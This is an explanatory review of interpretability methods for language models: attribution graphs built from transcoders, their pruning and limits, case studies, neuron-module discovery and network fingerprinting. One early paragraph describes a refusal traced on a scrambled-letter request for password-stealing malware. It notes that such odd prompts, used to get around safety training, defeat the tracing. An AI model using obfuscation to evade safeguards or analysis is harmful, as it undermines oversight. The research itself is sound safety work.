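MLPs are hard to trace through because they are nonlinear and many of their neurons are polysemantic. The first step is therefore to replace every MLP with a transcoder. Instead of an ordinary, per-layer transcoder for each MLP, Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

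ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where a(k) lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real output, with a penalty for using many features. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active.

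Replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model, which only roughly matches the original. For the research model, the two made the same top prediction on only 50% of the test prompts, though these excluded the easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident.

The second step corrects the copy for the prompt under study so that its output matches the original model's. The researchers run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation, and add that difference to the copy as a constant. Each constant becomes an error node in the graph. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot identify what produced the errors.

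In the third step, the researchers record how much weight each attention head gave to each position and the factors by which the model rescaled the stream, then hold these numbers fixed. With constant weights, each head applies a linear map. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that each feature applies to its own input.

This corrected copy, the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. The match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because a transcoder that output only zeros would also match, with the error nodes containing every MLP's entire contribution.

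Error nodes sometimes prevent researchers from tracing an output back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace a model's refusal of a request, written with scrambled letters, for password-stealing malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not connect the refusal to anything in the request. Transcoders probably do worst on text unlike their training data. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people who try to get around a model's safety training often write strange prompts.

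### The arithmetic of an edge

The weight of an edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the effective weight, the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of the source's activation. The effective weight adds up all the linear routes from s to t. The route straight through the residual stream contributes a dot product like the w · d of a structural edge, which is the same for every prompt. Routes through attention heads depend on the frozen attention weights, and so on the prompt. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a target, so the cost grows with the number of active features instead of the number of pairs.

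An example with invented numbers has three nodes: a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 5, a "Texas" feature, and the logit for "Austin", which is the score the model converts into that token's probability.

| Edge | Source activation × effective weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 5 × 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Texas → Austin | 4 × 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Dallas → Austin | 5 × 0.12 | 0.6 |

The "Texas" feature receives an input of 4, and if that is above its threshold, its activation is also 4. The logit receives 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. The edges into a node always add up to its input.

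Like the Jacobian, this bookkeeping can give the wrong effect for a larger change. Suppose the "Texas" feature's threshold is 1.5, and an experimenter lowers "Dallas" from 5 to 1.5. Scaling the edges in proportion predicts a logit of 0.9. But the input to "Texas" is then 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off and the logit receives only 0.18 through the direct edge. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate further away.

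The formula also makes every edge out of an inactive feature zero, so the graph omits these features even though their inactivity can help explain the output. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default. Features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what turned the "can't answer" features off, but they are missing from the graph of the answer. The researchers found them by comparing questions about Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin".

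### Pruning by total influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of the edges into the same target, so that each node's incoming shares add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If A is now the table of shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

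B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers the two-step paths, A³ the three-step paths, and so on, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the transcoder in the example had missed something, so that "Dallas" supplied only 3 of the 4 units of input to "Texas" and an error node supplied the fourth. The shares into "Texas" are then 0.75 from "Dallas" and 0.25 from the error node. The shares into the logit are 0.8 from "Texas" and 0.2 from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on the answer is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and the influence of the error node is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

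Ameisen and colleagues use the same calculation to score whole graphs. Their replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. In this example, it is 0.8 if the word "Dallas" fully accounts for the "Dallas" feature. Their completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit for important nodes whose inputs come mostly from sources other than errors.

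To prune, they rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the total, then treat the edges in a similar way with a cut-off of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On a prompt that asks the model to finish an acronym, different node cut-offs gave these graphs:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
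| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The default is a compromise that the researchers set by hand, so even the number of nodes in a graph partly reflects their choice.

Influence is a decent guide to which features matter. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph, measured the change in the features downstream, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and measured effect. But the match gets worse with distance. When they disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement) but diverged over further layers.

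### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known attribution graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have identified the state and then its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues looked at the texts on which each feature in the pruned graph was most active and the tokens it promoted, then grouped features with similar roles into what they call supernodes. This grouping involves a good deal of judgement. The "capital" supernode contains features for the English word and a feature that is active on its equivalents in several languages. A feature that is active on descriptions of landmarks in central Texas went into the "say Austin" supernode because, on this prompt, it mattered mainly for promoting the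 token "Austin". A feature about Texan law and government went into the "Texas" supernode because the legal part of its meaning was irrelevant to the prompt.

In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from "state". Separately, "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. This group and "Texas" both raise the logit for "Austin", directly and through "say Austin". There is also a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin". So the model seems to do both things at once, reasoning in two steps and using a memorised link. (Lindsey and colleagues point out that the combination of a direct and an indirect path is a feedforward loop, a motif familiar from gene networks.)

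The researchers tested the graph by suppressing supernodes in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model name things that were not capitals. Replacing "Texas" with features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

These are good results, but some of the confirmation was to be expected because the experimenters kept attention frozen. When they suppressed a feature, its effect on a directly connected feature followed almost automatically from the weights used to draw the edge. The drop in "Texas" is therefore weaker evidence than the change in the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues likewise treat effects on the output as the most important evidence. The experimenters also had to set features to negative multiples of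 their normal values, because setting them to zero often changes too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

The Dallas example is also a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal because they did not define "satisfying" or sample the prompts at random, but it comes from the people with the most practice at reading the graphs. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

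### When attention does the work

Freezing attention causes some of the failures. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which are correct but uninformative because they don't show how the model selected that token. An induction circuit selects it by matching the second "Aunt" with the first. Older methods could find this circuit in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs might be a step backwards here.

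Multiple-choice questions are harder to trace. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active just after the letter B in the list of options, but omits the step in which the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers found three features by hand that are active on correct options, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They are still partly guessing how the model uses these features to direct its attention.

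In principle, attention scores can be traced too. A head scores a position by taking the dot product of a query and a key. If the query is a sum of contributions qᵢ from features at the current position, and the key is a sum of contributions kⱼ from features at the earlier one, then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ

and each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The "Sally" prompt should have a large term that pairs "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". The trouble is the number of terms. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 for each head and each pair of positions, and the pattern may be spread over several heads, so that no single one makes sense. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training dictionaries for the attention layers as well, and consider attention one of the most important problems for future work.

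### A test on a known circuit

A graph is hard to check when nobody knows the true mechanism, so Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses a circuit that other researchers had already worked out. GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible two-digit year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed that certain MLP neurons promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

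Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and drew the graph for this one prompt. For each of the ten most likely outputs, it took the 16 features with the strongest edges. It then changed the starting year in about 100 further prompts and measured how much each feature directly promoted each possible answer.

The graph correctly traced the answer back to the end of "1711", and several of the top features were active just before large numbers in a sequence, in one case before a date in Roman numerals. But the strongest feature for one of the likely answers promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year, including "62" after a war that began in 1790. By contrast, the neurons found in 2023 adjust to the starting year, as a real comparison should. Another feature did depend on the starting year, but it contributed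 only for years between 6 and 14.

A feature that always promotes years above 12 looks like a comparison when the starting year is 11. If Goodfire had stopped at the single graph, it could easily have mislabelled the feature "greater than." The feature's narrowness suggests that the transcoder may break one general comparison into many local ones, though Goodfire tested only one small model.

### Planning in models of different sizes

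In one rhyming poem, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Haiku after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", before the model had begun the next line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count an internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. Being able to predict the word from the model's activations is not enough, because a model that always wrote the same token would be predictable without planning anything.

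In the simplest task, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an", but only because the next word is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" on more than 80% of the examples that called for it, the two smallest models always chose "a", and performance rose smoothly with size in between. In the attribution graphs, "accountant" features fed into features that promote "an".

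Ablating such features made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five fixed many of the errors, while multiplying random features did not. Ablating or multiplying the original features made little difference to examples that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default and requires no plan. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which blocks indirect routes. The effects shrank, so the "accountant" features seem to work partly through the intermediate features in the graph. This is better evidence for a multi-step path than most tests of attribution graphs provide, because the direct edge alone could not have produced the result.

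The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had the same kind of features, but fewer were active when a model got the article wrong. A behavioural test would have shown the error but not the features.

Results were weaker for rhyming couplets. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often represented the rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. The finding about Haiku therefore does not fully carry over to these models. The difference could be due to model size, training, or the transcoders.

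### Cross-layer features, per-layer features or neurons

Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders, while Goodfire and the two Anthropic papers used cross-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two, with 10 million features each. These figures are for single example prompts:

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length (a country-and-capital analogy) | 2.3 | 3.7 |
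| Completeness score (a sentence about telephone interviews) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score (same sentence) | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The paths are shorter because models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and the cross-layer graph merges the repeated features. In the analogy, it merged a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features from the per-layer graph into features at the first layer. Shorter paths leave less to read, and one missing feature is less likely to break them.

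But the chain may have been real. In the per-layer graph, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph cannot show this reinforcement. When the researchers disturbed the models, both types of transcoder matched the direction of the original model's changes about equally well. So cross-layer transcoders are easier to read, but there is little evidence that they are more faithful to the original model. They also take a lot of computing to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

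Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a graph that keeps all of them needs no error nodes. But in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder. This seems to conflict with Arora and co-workers' finding that neuron circuits can be as sparse and faithful as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

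The two comparisons differ in important ways, however. Ameisen and colleagues kept only neurons whose activation exceeded a cut-off and set the rest to zero. This can remove neurons that matter, because a neuron with a small activation may have large outgoing weights, and thousands of small contributions can add up. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, which Ameisen and colleagues consider poorly suited to circuits. The evidence suggests trying neurons first, especially for a model that has no transcoder yet, but it does not show that neurons work better than good transcoders. The main drawback is that polysemantic neurons are harder to label.

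### Automatic grouping and labelling

According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced reader can usually understand the overall picture in a graph in one to two hours, and checking it takes longer. Most of that time goes into labelling features and sorting them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by the directions they write and by their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed, partly because the right grouping depends on the prompt. For example, three features for different uses of the word "digital" belong together in a graph about acronyms, where only the word's first letter matters.

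*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) addresses this by testing features on new prompts. The procedure takes a finished graph, proposes concepts that might be relevant, measures how well each feature's activity matches each concept, and groups features that behave alike. The forum post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* explains that the idea came from several days of annotating the Dallas graph by hand. Other people can repeat the measurements used to form the groups, but the results still depend on which concepts the procedure proposes. Two features can also respond to the same concept yet have different effects on the output.

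*ADAG* (2026) takes those effects into account. It uses a gradient-based tracing method from Arora and colleagues, then builds an "attribution profile" for each feature. Over a set of examples, the profile records how strongly each part of the input drove the feature and how much the feature contributed to each output. A language model uses these profiles to write and check descriptions. *ADAG* also defines a metric for each stage, and its design scored better on these metrics than the alternatives its developers tried. The metrics are useful for choosing between designs, but a description that scores well could still be wrong about the mechanism. An automatic labeller could make Goodfire's "greater than" mistake thousands of times unless its examples vary the starting year.

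### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and combining several graphs is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model says "during", and the features in larger transcoders were narrower still. Two graphs can therefore describe the same mechanism without sharing the relevant features, so a researcher who matches them feature by feature will underestimate how general the mechanism is.

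Another option is to ignore the prompt and use only the part of the effective weight that is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest of these weights made no sense. Millions of features share one residual stream, so some have large weights between them only because their directions overlap, even if they are never active together. To filter these out, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active at the same time, which made many more of the connections interpretable. But if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the filter also removes some of the strongest inhibitory connections.

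The approach worked best on addition, where the researchers could run all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and keep only the features active on at least ten of them. Features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" fed into features for "a sum ending in 5", as did features for 7 plus 8. Even on addition, the researchers mislabelled some features when they relied on examples of ordinary text. They mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, and noticed only when they plotted its activity on every problem.

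## Finding groups of units that work together

Sorting features into groups by hand is slow, and groups made for one prompt may not suit another. Module finding uses an algorithm instead, usually on a graph that covers many prompts. The algorithm will divide even a graph made from noise into modules, so researchers have to check that the members of a module work together.

### Co-expression modules in biology

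The best-known biological method is weighted gene co-expression network analysis. *WGCNA* (Langfelder and Horvath, 2008) presents a software package for it and reports uses in cancer research, mouse and yeast genetics, and brain imaging. The method starts with the correlations between genes and raises each one to a power. At a power of 6, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.53 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.016, so the ratio between them grows from 1.8 to about 34.

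The power replaces a cut-off, which would keep strong edges and delete weak ones. Cut-offs are especially risky for finding modules because they create extra triangles, which an algorithm could easily mistake for modules. Masuda and colleagues point out this inflation and note that even a network built from independent random data ends up highly clustered. The power avoids a sharp boundary, but it doesn't remove edges between genes that merely share a regulator.

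The next step measures topological overlap, which is high for two genes that have strong connections to the same other genes. Xu, Zafirov and colleagues (2020), in *FREEtree*, give the formula as

w(u, v) = (q(u, v) + a(u, v)) / (min(c(u), c(v)) + 1 − a(u, v))

where a(u, v) is the correlation between genes u and v after raising to the power, and c(u) is the sum of all of u's connections. The term q(u, v) covers the shared neighbours. For every other gene r, it multiplies a(u, r) by a(r, v), then adds up the products.

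Suppose two genes correlate at 0.5, so that a(u, v) is 0.016. If they have no other connections, their overlap is also 0.016. If each also correlates at 0.8 with the same three genes, those connections are 0.26 each, q is 0.21, and the overlap rises to 0.12. The shared neighbours make the overlap about eight times as large, even though the pair's own correlation is the same in both cases.

Hierarchical clustering then starts with every gene on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, which produces a tree. Cutting the tree's branches gives the modules, and genes that fit nowhere go into a leftover "grey" module. Biologists summarise each module with its eigengene, the first principal component of its genes' expression, which is the single profile that accounts for the most variation among them. They can also use the module's best-connected gene. This lets them compare a few dozen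 profiles, instead of thousands of genes, with a trait such as a disease.

An analyst could run the same steps on a language model, with units in place of genes and prompts in place of experimental conditions, but there are two problems. First, biologists choose the power that makes the network roughly scale-free, with a few hubs and many poorly connected genes, and nobody has shown that a transformer's graph should look like this. Second, sparse units have tiny correlations even when they are clearly connected. The two neurons with 400 joint appearances in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.014. Raising that to the sixth power gives less than one part in a hundred billion, so the first step would erase their connection. The main studies of language models share WGCNA's aim but use other algorithms.

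### Scoring a division of the graph

A common approach in network science is to define a score for any possible division of a graph and search for the division that scores highest. The most familiar score is modularity:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (K/2m)² ], summed over all modules

Here L is the total weight of the edges inside a module, K is the sum of its nodes' connections, and m is the total weight of the edges in the graph. The first term is the share of edge weight inside the module. The second is the share expected inside it under a null model, where every node keeps its total connections but makes them at random.

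Maximizing modularity can merge small modules in large graphs. For example, a ring might consist of groups of five nodes, with all ten possible edges inside each group and a single edge joining each group to the next. The obvious modules are the groups. Merging two neighbouring groups brings one more edge inside a module, while the expected number of edges between them under the null model is 22²/(2m). Each group adds 11 edges to m, so once the ring has more than 22 groups, the expected number drops below one and merging neighbours raises modularity, even though the groups themselves haven't changed. A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so merging of this kind could hide many small mechanisms.

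The Constant Potts objective avoids the problem by leaving out the size of the graph:

H = Σ [ W − γ n(n − 1)/2 ], summed over all modules

where W is the total edge weight inside a module, n is its number of nodes, and γ is a number that the analyst chooses, called the resolution. A module of n nodes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the formula charges a fee of γ for each pair. Six neurons form 15 pairs. If the edges between them have a total weight of 900, an average of 60 per pair, the outcome depends on the fee:

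| Resolution | Score of the six together | Score of six separate neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 900 − 15 × 32 = 420 | 0 | They hold together |
| 64 | 900 − 15 × 64 = −60 | 0 | They split |

At a resolution of 64, a more tightly connected pair or trio among the six units might still form a smaller module. Higher resolutions give smaller modules, and the formula does not determine which resolution is right.

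Finding the best division exactly is impractical for large graphs, so researchers use fast approximate searches. The popular Louvain algorithm moves single nodes between modules whenever that raises the score, then collapses each module into one node and repeats on the smaller graph. But if a node that linked two halves of a module moves elsewhere, the halves can remain in one module with no connection between them, and they can't separate after the collapse. The Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck published in 2019, adds a refinement step before each collapse. It rebuilds every module from single nodes, merging only those that are well connected, and collapses the resulting pieces instead of the whole module. This guarantees that each final module is connected, but not that the division is the best possible.

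### Ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B

The largest attempt to find modules in a language model is the neuron study by Shilov and colleagues. They started from ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical web text, with about half a million more on topics such as code and quiz questions. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token by

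a = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's most likely next token. The derivative says how fast the log probability of that token changes as the activation changes, so the product estimates the effect of switching the neuron off. As a check, the researchers looked for neurons that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

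They kept the top five neurons per layer in the first 30 of the model's 32 layers, because attributions in the last two were spread over too many neurons. Each prompt therefore gave 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs. They connected two neurons if the pair appeared together on at least five prompts and the z-score for their joint appearances was at least 8, and they used that z-score as the edge weight. Since z-scores already account for how often each neuron appears, the edge weights include a null model, so it makes sense to use an objective without one.

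They ran the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts objective at six resolutions (32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024), pooled the results, and kept modules of up to 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons from the modules. These resolutions only suit this amount of data, because z-scores grow with the number of prompts. With a tenth as many prompts, the six neurons' average weight would fall from 60 to about 19, and they would split even at a resolution of 32.

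So far, the modules are only statistical groups. Shilov and colleagues then ran three tests on up to ten million held-out prompts, which they had not used to build the graph. Each test sets some neurons to zero in a chosen subset of the module's layers and measures the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero if the two are identical.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
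|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The module's own neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the module and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

A module explains a prompt only if it passes all three tests on the same layers. Without the third test, a module could look sufficient just because those layers didn't matter for that prompt.

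Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. If ablating the module changes these to 30% and 70%, the divergence is 0.79 (using natural logarithms), which meets the threshold for necessity. If the module alone gives 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.12, which meets the threshold for sufficiency. A module can therefore count as sufficient even if it loses a noticeable part of the model's confidence.

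The clearest case is the six-neuron module that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". The full module passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This doesn't show how many "an" prompts the module misses, so the researchers sampled 8,000 "an" prompts without regard to the module. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. For example, ablating the module's neurons changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". When the researchers kept only the module's six neurons and four "always on" neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

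Ablating nearly all the MLP neurons in the six layers gave a median of 3.15, less damage than ablating the module's six neurons alone. The researchers call the two effects comparable, but the difference may mean that other neurons in these layers promote the wrong words and that the module's neurons normally outweigh them. The six neurons can also partly compensate for one another, so the module matters more than any single member.

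### Coverage and the random baseline

Most of the model's behaviour is not as tidy as the choice of a word after "an". These are the shares of held-out prompts that a module explained under different criteria:

| Layers that one module must explain | Largest module allowed | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
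| At least 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

"Explained" means that the module accounts for what the MLPs in those layers contribute to the prediction, while attention and all other layers run normally. The one-layer figure is also weaker evidence for modules than it looks, because a module may have only one neuron in the layer that passes, as the "an" module does in each of its six layers. In that case, the test covers only that neuron. The 3.3% that need at least twelve layers are better evidence of neurons working together.

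There are also many chances to pass the tests by luck. Shilov and colleagues tried each run of consecutive layers in a module's list, so a module with six layers gets 21 attempts per prompt, and a prompt can have many candidate modules. They therefore compare the 10.3% with a random baseline, which they report as 3% "in the same setup".

The random baseline comes from a separate experiment, which built its graph from one million prompts instead of ten million. It tested the modules on 852,263 prompts instead of about 8.9 million, and counted only the first 10,000 modules. A fair comparison uses only that experiment, where real modules explained 9.94% of the prompts and random ones explained 2.91%. Real modules did about 3.4 times as well, so the difference in setup barely affects the conclusion.

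The baseline is fairly demanding because its random modules still consist of influential neurons. The researchers built them by taking modules that had explained at least one prompt and swapping neurons between them within each layer, which preserved the modules' sizes and layers and how often each neuron occurred. But this baseline covers only the one-layer criterion, and a similar baseline for twelve layers would be more informative.

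The same experiment compared different ways of choosing the top five neurons. Modules built from scores that used only the derivative explained 6.31% of prompts. Those built from scores that used only activations explained between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below the random baseline. This suggests that co-activation can be a poor guide to finding modules, at least in this model, because neurons that are strongly active together do not necessarily produce the next word together.

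### What the neuron modules do

Shilov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort 5,281 of the modules into classes that people had defined in advance. These modules all came from resolution 256, and each had explained at least ten held-out prompts. For each module, they gave the classifier up to 100 prompts with the predictions before and after ablation.

| Class | Typical job | Share of explained prompts | Share of modules |
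|---|---|---|---|
| Set phrases | Completing "take into account" | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | Holding down one overused word | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | Choosing "is" or "are" after "there" | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Word completion | Finishing a word split into several tokens | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | Promoting football vocabulary | 3.0% | 9.0% |
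| Retrieval and computation | Adding two numbers | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | Mixed or unclear effects | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Many of these jobs are very small. One module promotes "each" when the phrase "each other" is coming, and another, of two neurons, suppresses the word "fraction". In a few more interesting cases, ablating seven neurons stopped the model from repeating the filename "Delta.exe" from earlier in a text, and ablating a 42-neuron module changed its answer to "799 = 17 ×" from 47 to 43. Grammar modules are rare but widely used, which is why their two shares differ so much. Token suppression happens mostly in the last layers, whereas retrieval and computation peak around layers 17 to 22.

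The researchers warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad, and treat the table only as an illustration. The instructions to the classifier also stated how common two of the rarer labels should be, based on a review of 1,378 modules by hand, so the counts aren't fully independent of that review. There is no outside list of the true modules to check them against. (Models trained on gene data, such as Geneformer and scGPT, are easier in this respect, since some gene modules are already known.)

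The attributions and ablations cover only the last token of a prompt, so in "2 + 5 =" the method would miss neurons that process the 2 or the 5 where they appear. The Leiden algorithm also puts each neuron in exactly one module at a given resolution, so a neuron with two functions ends up in only one of its groups, although pooling the six resolutions allows some overlap. The best single resolution explained 5.7% of prompts, and all six together explained 10.3%. Adding eight more resolutions raised this only to 10.4%, so tuning the number of resolutions further would gain little.

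The 90% may therefore be missing because some computations involve too many neurons, and others were too rare in the data or undetectable with the attribution score. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training gives dedicated neurons to common tasks with precise answers, such as closing a bracket. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that their method also finds common behaviours more easily.

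### Networks from independent component analysis

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* uses independent component analysis, a method borrowed from brain imaging. It treats the recorded signals as mixtures of hidden sources, much as several microphones in a room record mixtures of the same voices. In the formula X = AS, X holds the recorded signals, S the sources, and A the weight of each source in each signal. The method estimates sources that are as statistically independent as possible. The units that contribute most to a source form a functional network, and one unit can belong to several networks.

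The study uses GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. Its units aren't neurons in the usual sense but the entries of the vector that each MLP writes into the residual stream. The researchers first derived ten template networks from a pool of 100 texts, then analysed 100 other texts one at a time and counted the networks that resembled a template. They did this for news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. Added up over all the templates and text types, the counts were:

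| Model | Matches |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,716 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 648 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 19 |

Two networks counted as a match if the units they shared made up more than 20% of the distinct units across both. Two networks of 30 units reach that level by sharing ten. Even with this loose standard, matches almost disappeared in the largest model. The researchers think that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to capture them. Using more components and longer texts could test this. For now, the evidence for recurring networks comes mainly from the smaller models.

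The effect of masking a network varied widely. On the task of sorting news by topic, GPT-2 scored 86.1%. Masking 36 units in one network cut this to 57.5%, while masking 72 units in another left it at 84.7%. Only four of the ten networks had a large effect, and masking all ten gave 55.6%, only slightly lower than masking the most important one alone. Masking about 1,380 random units, 15% of the total, gave 84.9%. This suggests that the important networks contain unusual units, but the random units were probably much less active on average, so an equally active set would be a fairer comparison.

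In the two larger models, masking ten networks often reduced accuracy to zero. Random guessing would score about 50% on a two-way task such as judging whether a film review is positive, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. The masked units must matter for producing text at all, which is different from having a particular function. One possible reason is that in many transformers, some entries of the residual stream have very large values that the rest of the model depends on. The main results for these two models include no comparison with random masking.

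The researchers also did the reverse, keeping the networks and masking everything else. With 512 components, GPT-2 regained its full accuracy on news using 1,606 units, about 17% of the total. Some of the other recoveries are less meaningful. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, both larger models scored exactly 69.13% with 64, 128, 256 and 512 components. They were probably giving the same answer for every sentence, since two different models would be unlikely to get the same score all eight times by telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

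### Networks as fingerprints

Several of the same researchers later used these networks to detect copied models. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) run two models on the same ten texts and extract 64 networks from each. They average the activity of each network's main units at each token, which gives one series per network. They use rank correlation, which measures whether two series rise and fall together regardless of scale, to compare every series from one model with every series from the other. The fingerprint score is the highest average correlation among the 4,096 pairs.

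They compare the score with CKA, an established measure of the similarity between two models' activations:

| Models | Related? | Fingerprint score | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Yes | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Yes | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | No | 0.38 | 0.79 |
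| ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B | No | 0.32 | 0.91 |

The fingerprint separates related from unrelated models better than CKA does. It still works for Solar-10.7B, whose developers expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48 and trained it further. It also recognises models after pruning has removed half their parameters, though one scored only just above 0.5, the level Liu and colleagues treat as strong.

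However, these scores are weak evidence for accusing a company of copying. The lowest score within a family was 0.46, only slightly above the highest between unrelated models, 0.38, and the comparison included only seven pairs of unrelated models. Picking the best of 4,096 pairs will also produce a fairly high score for some unrelated models.

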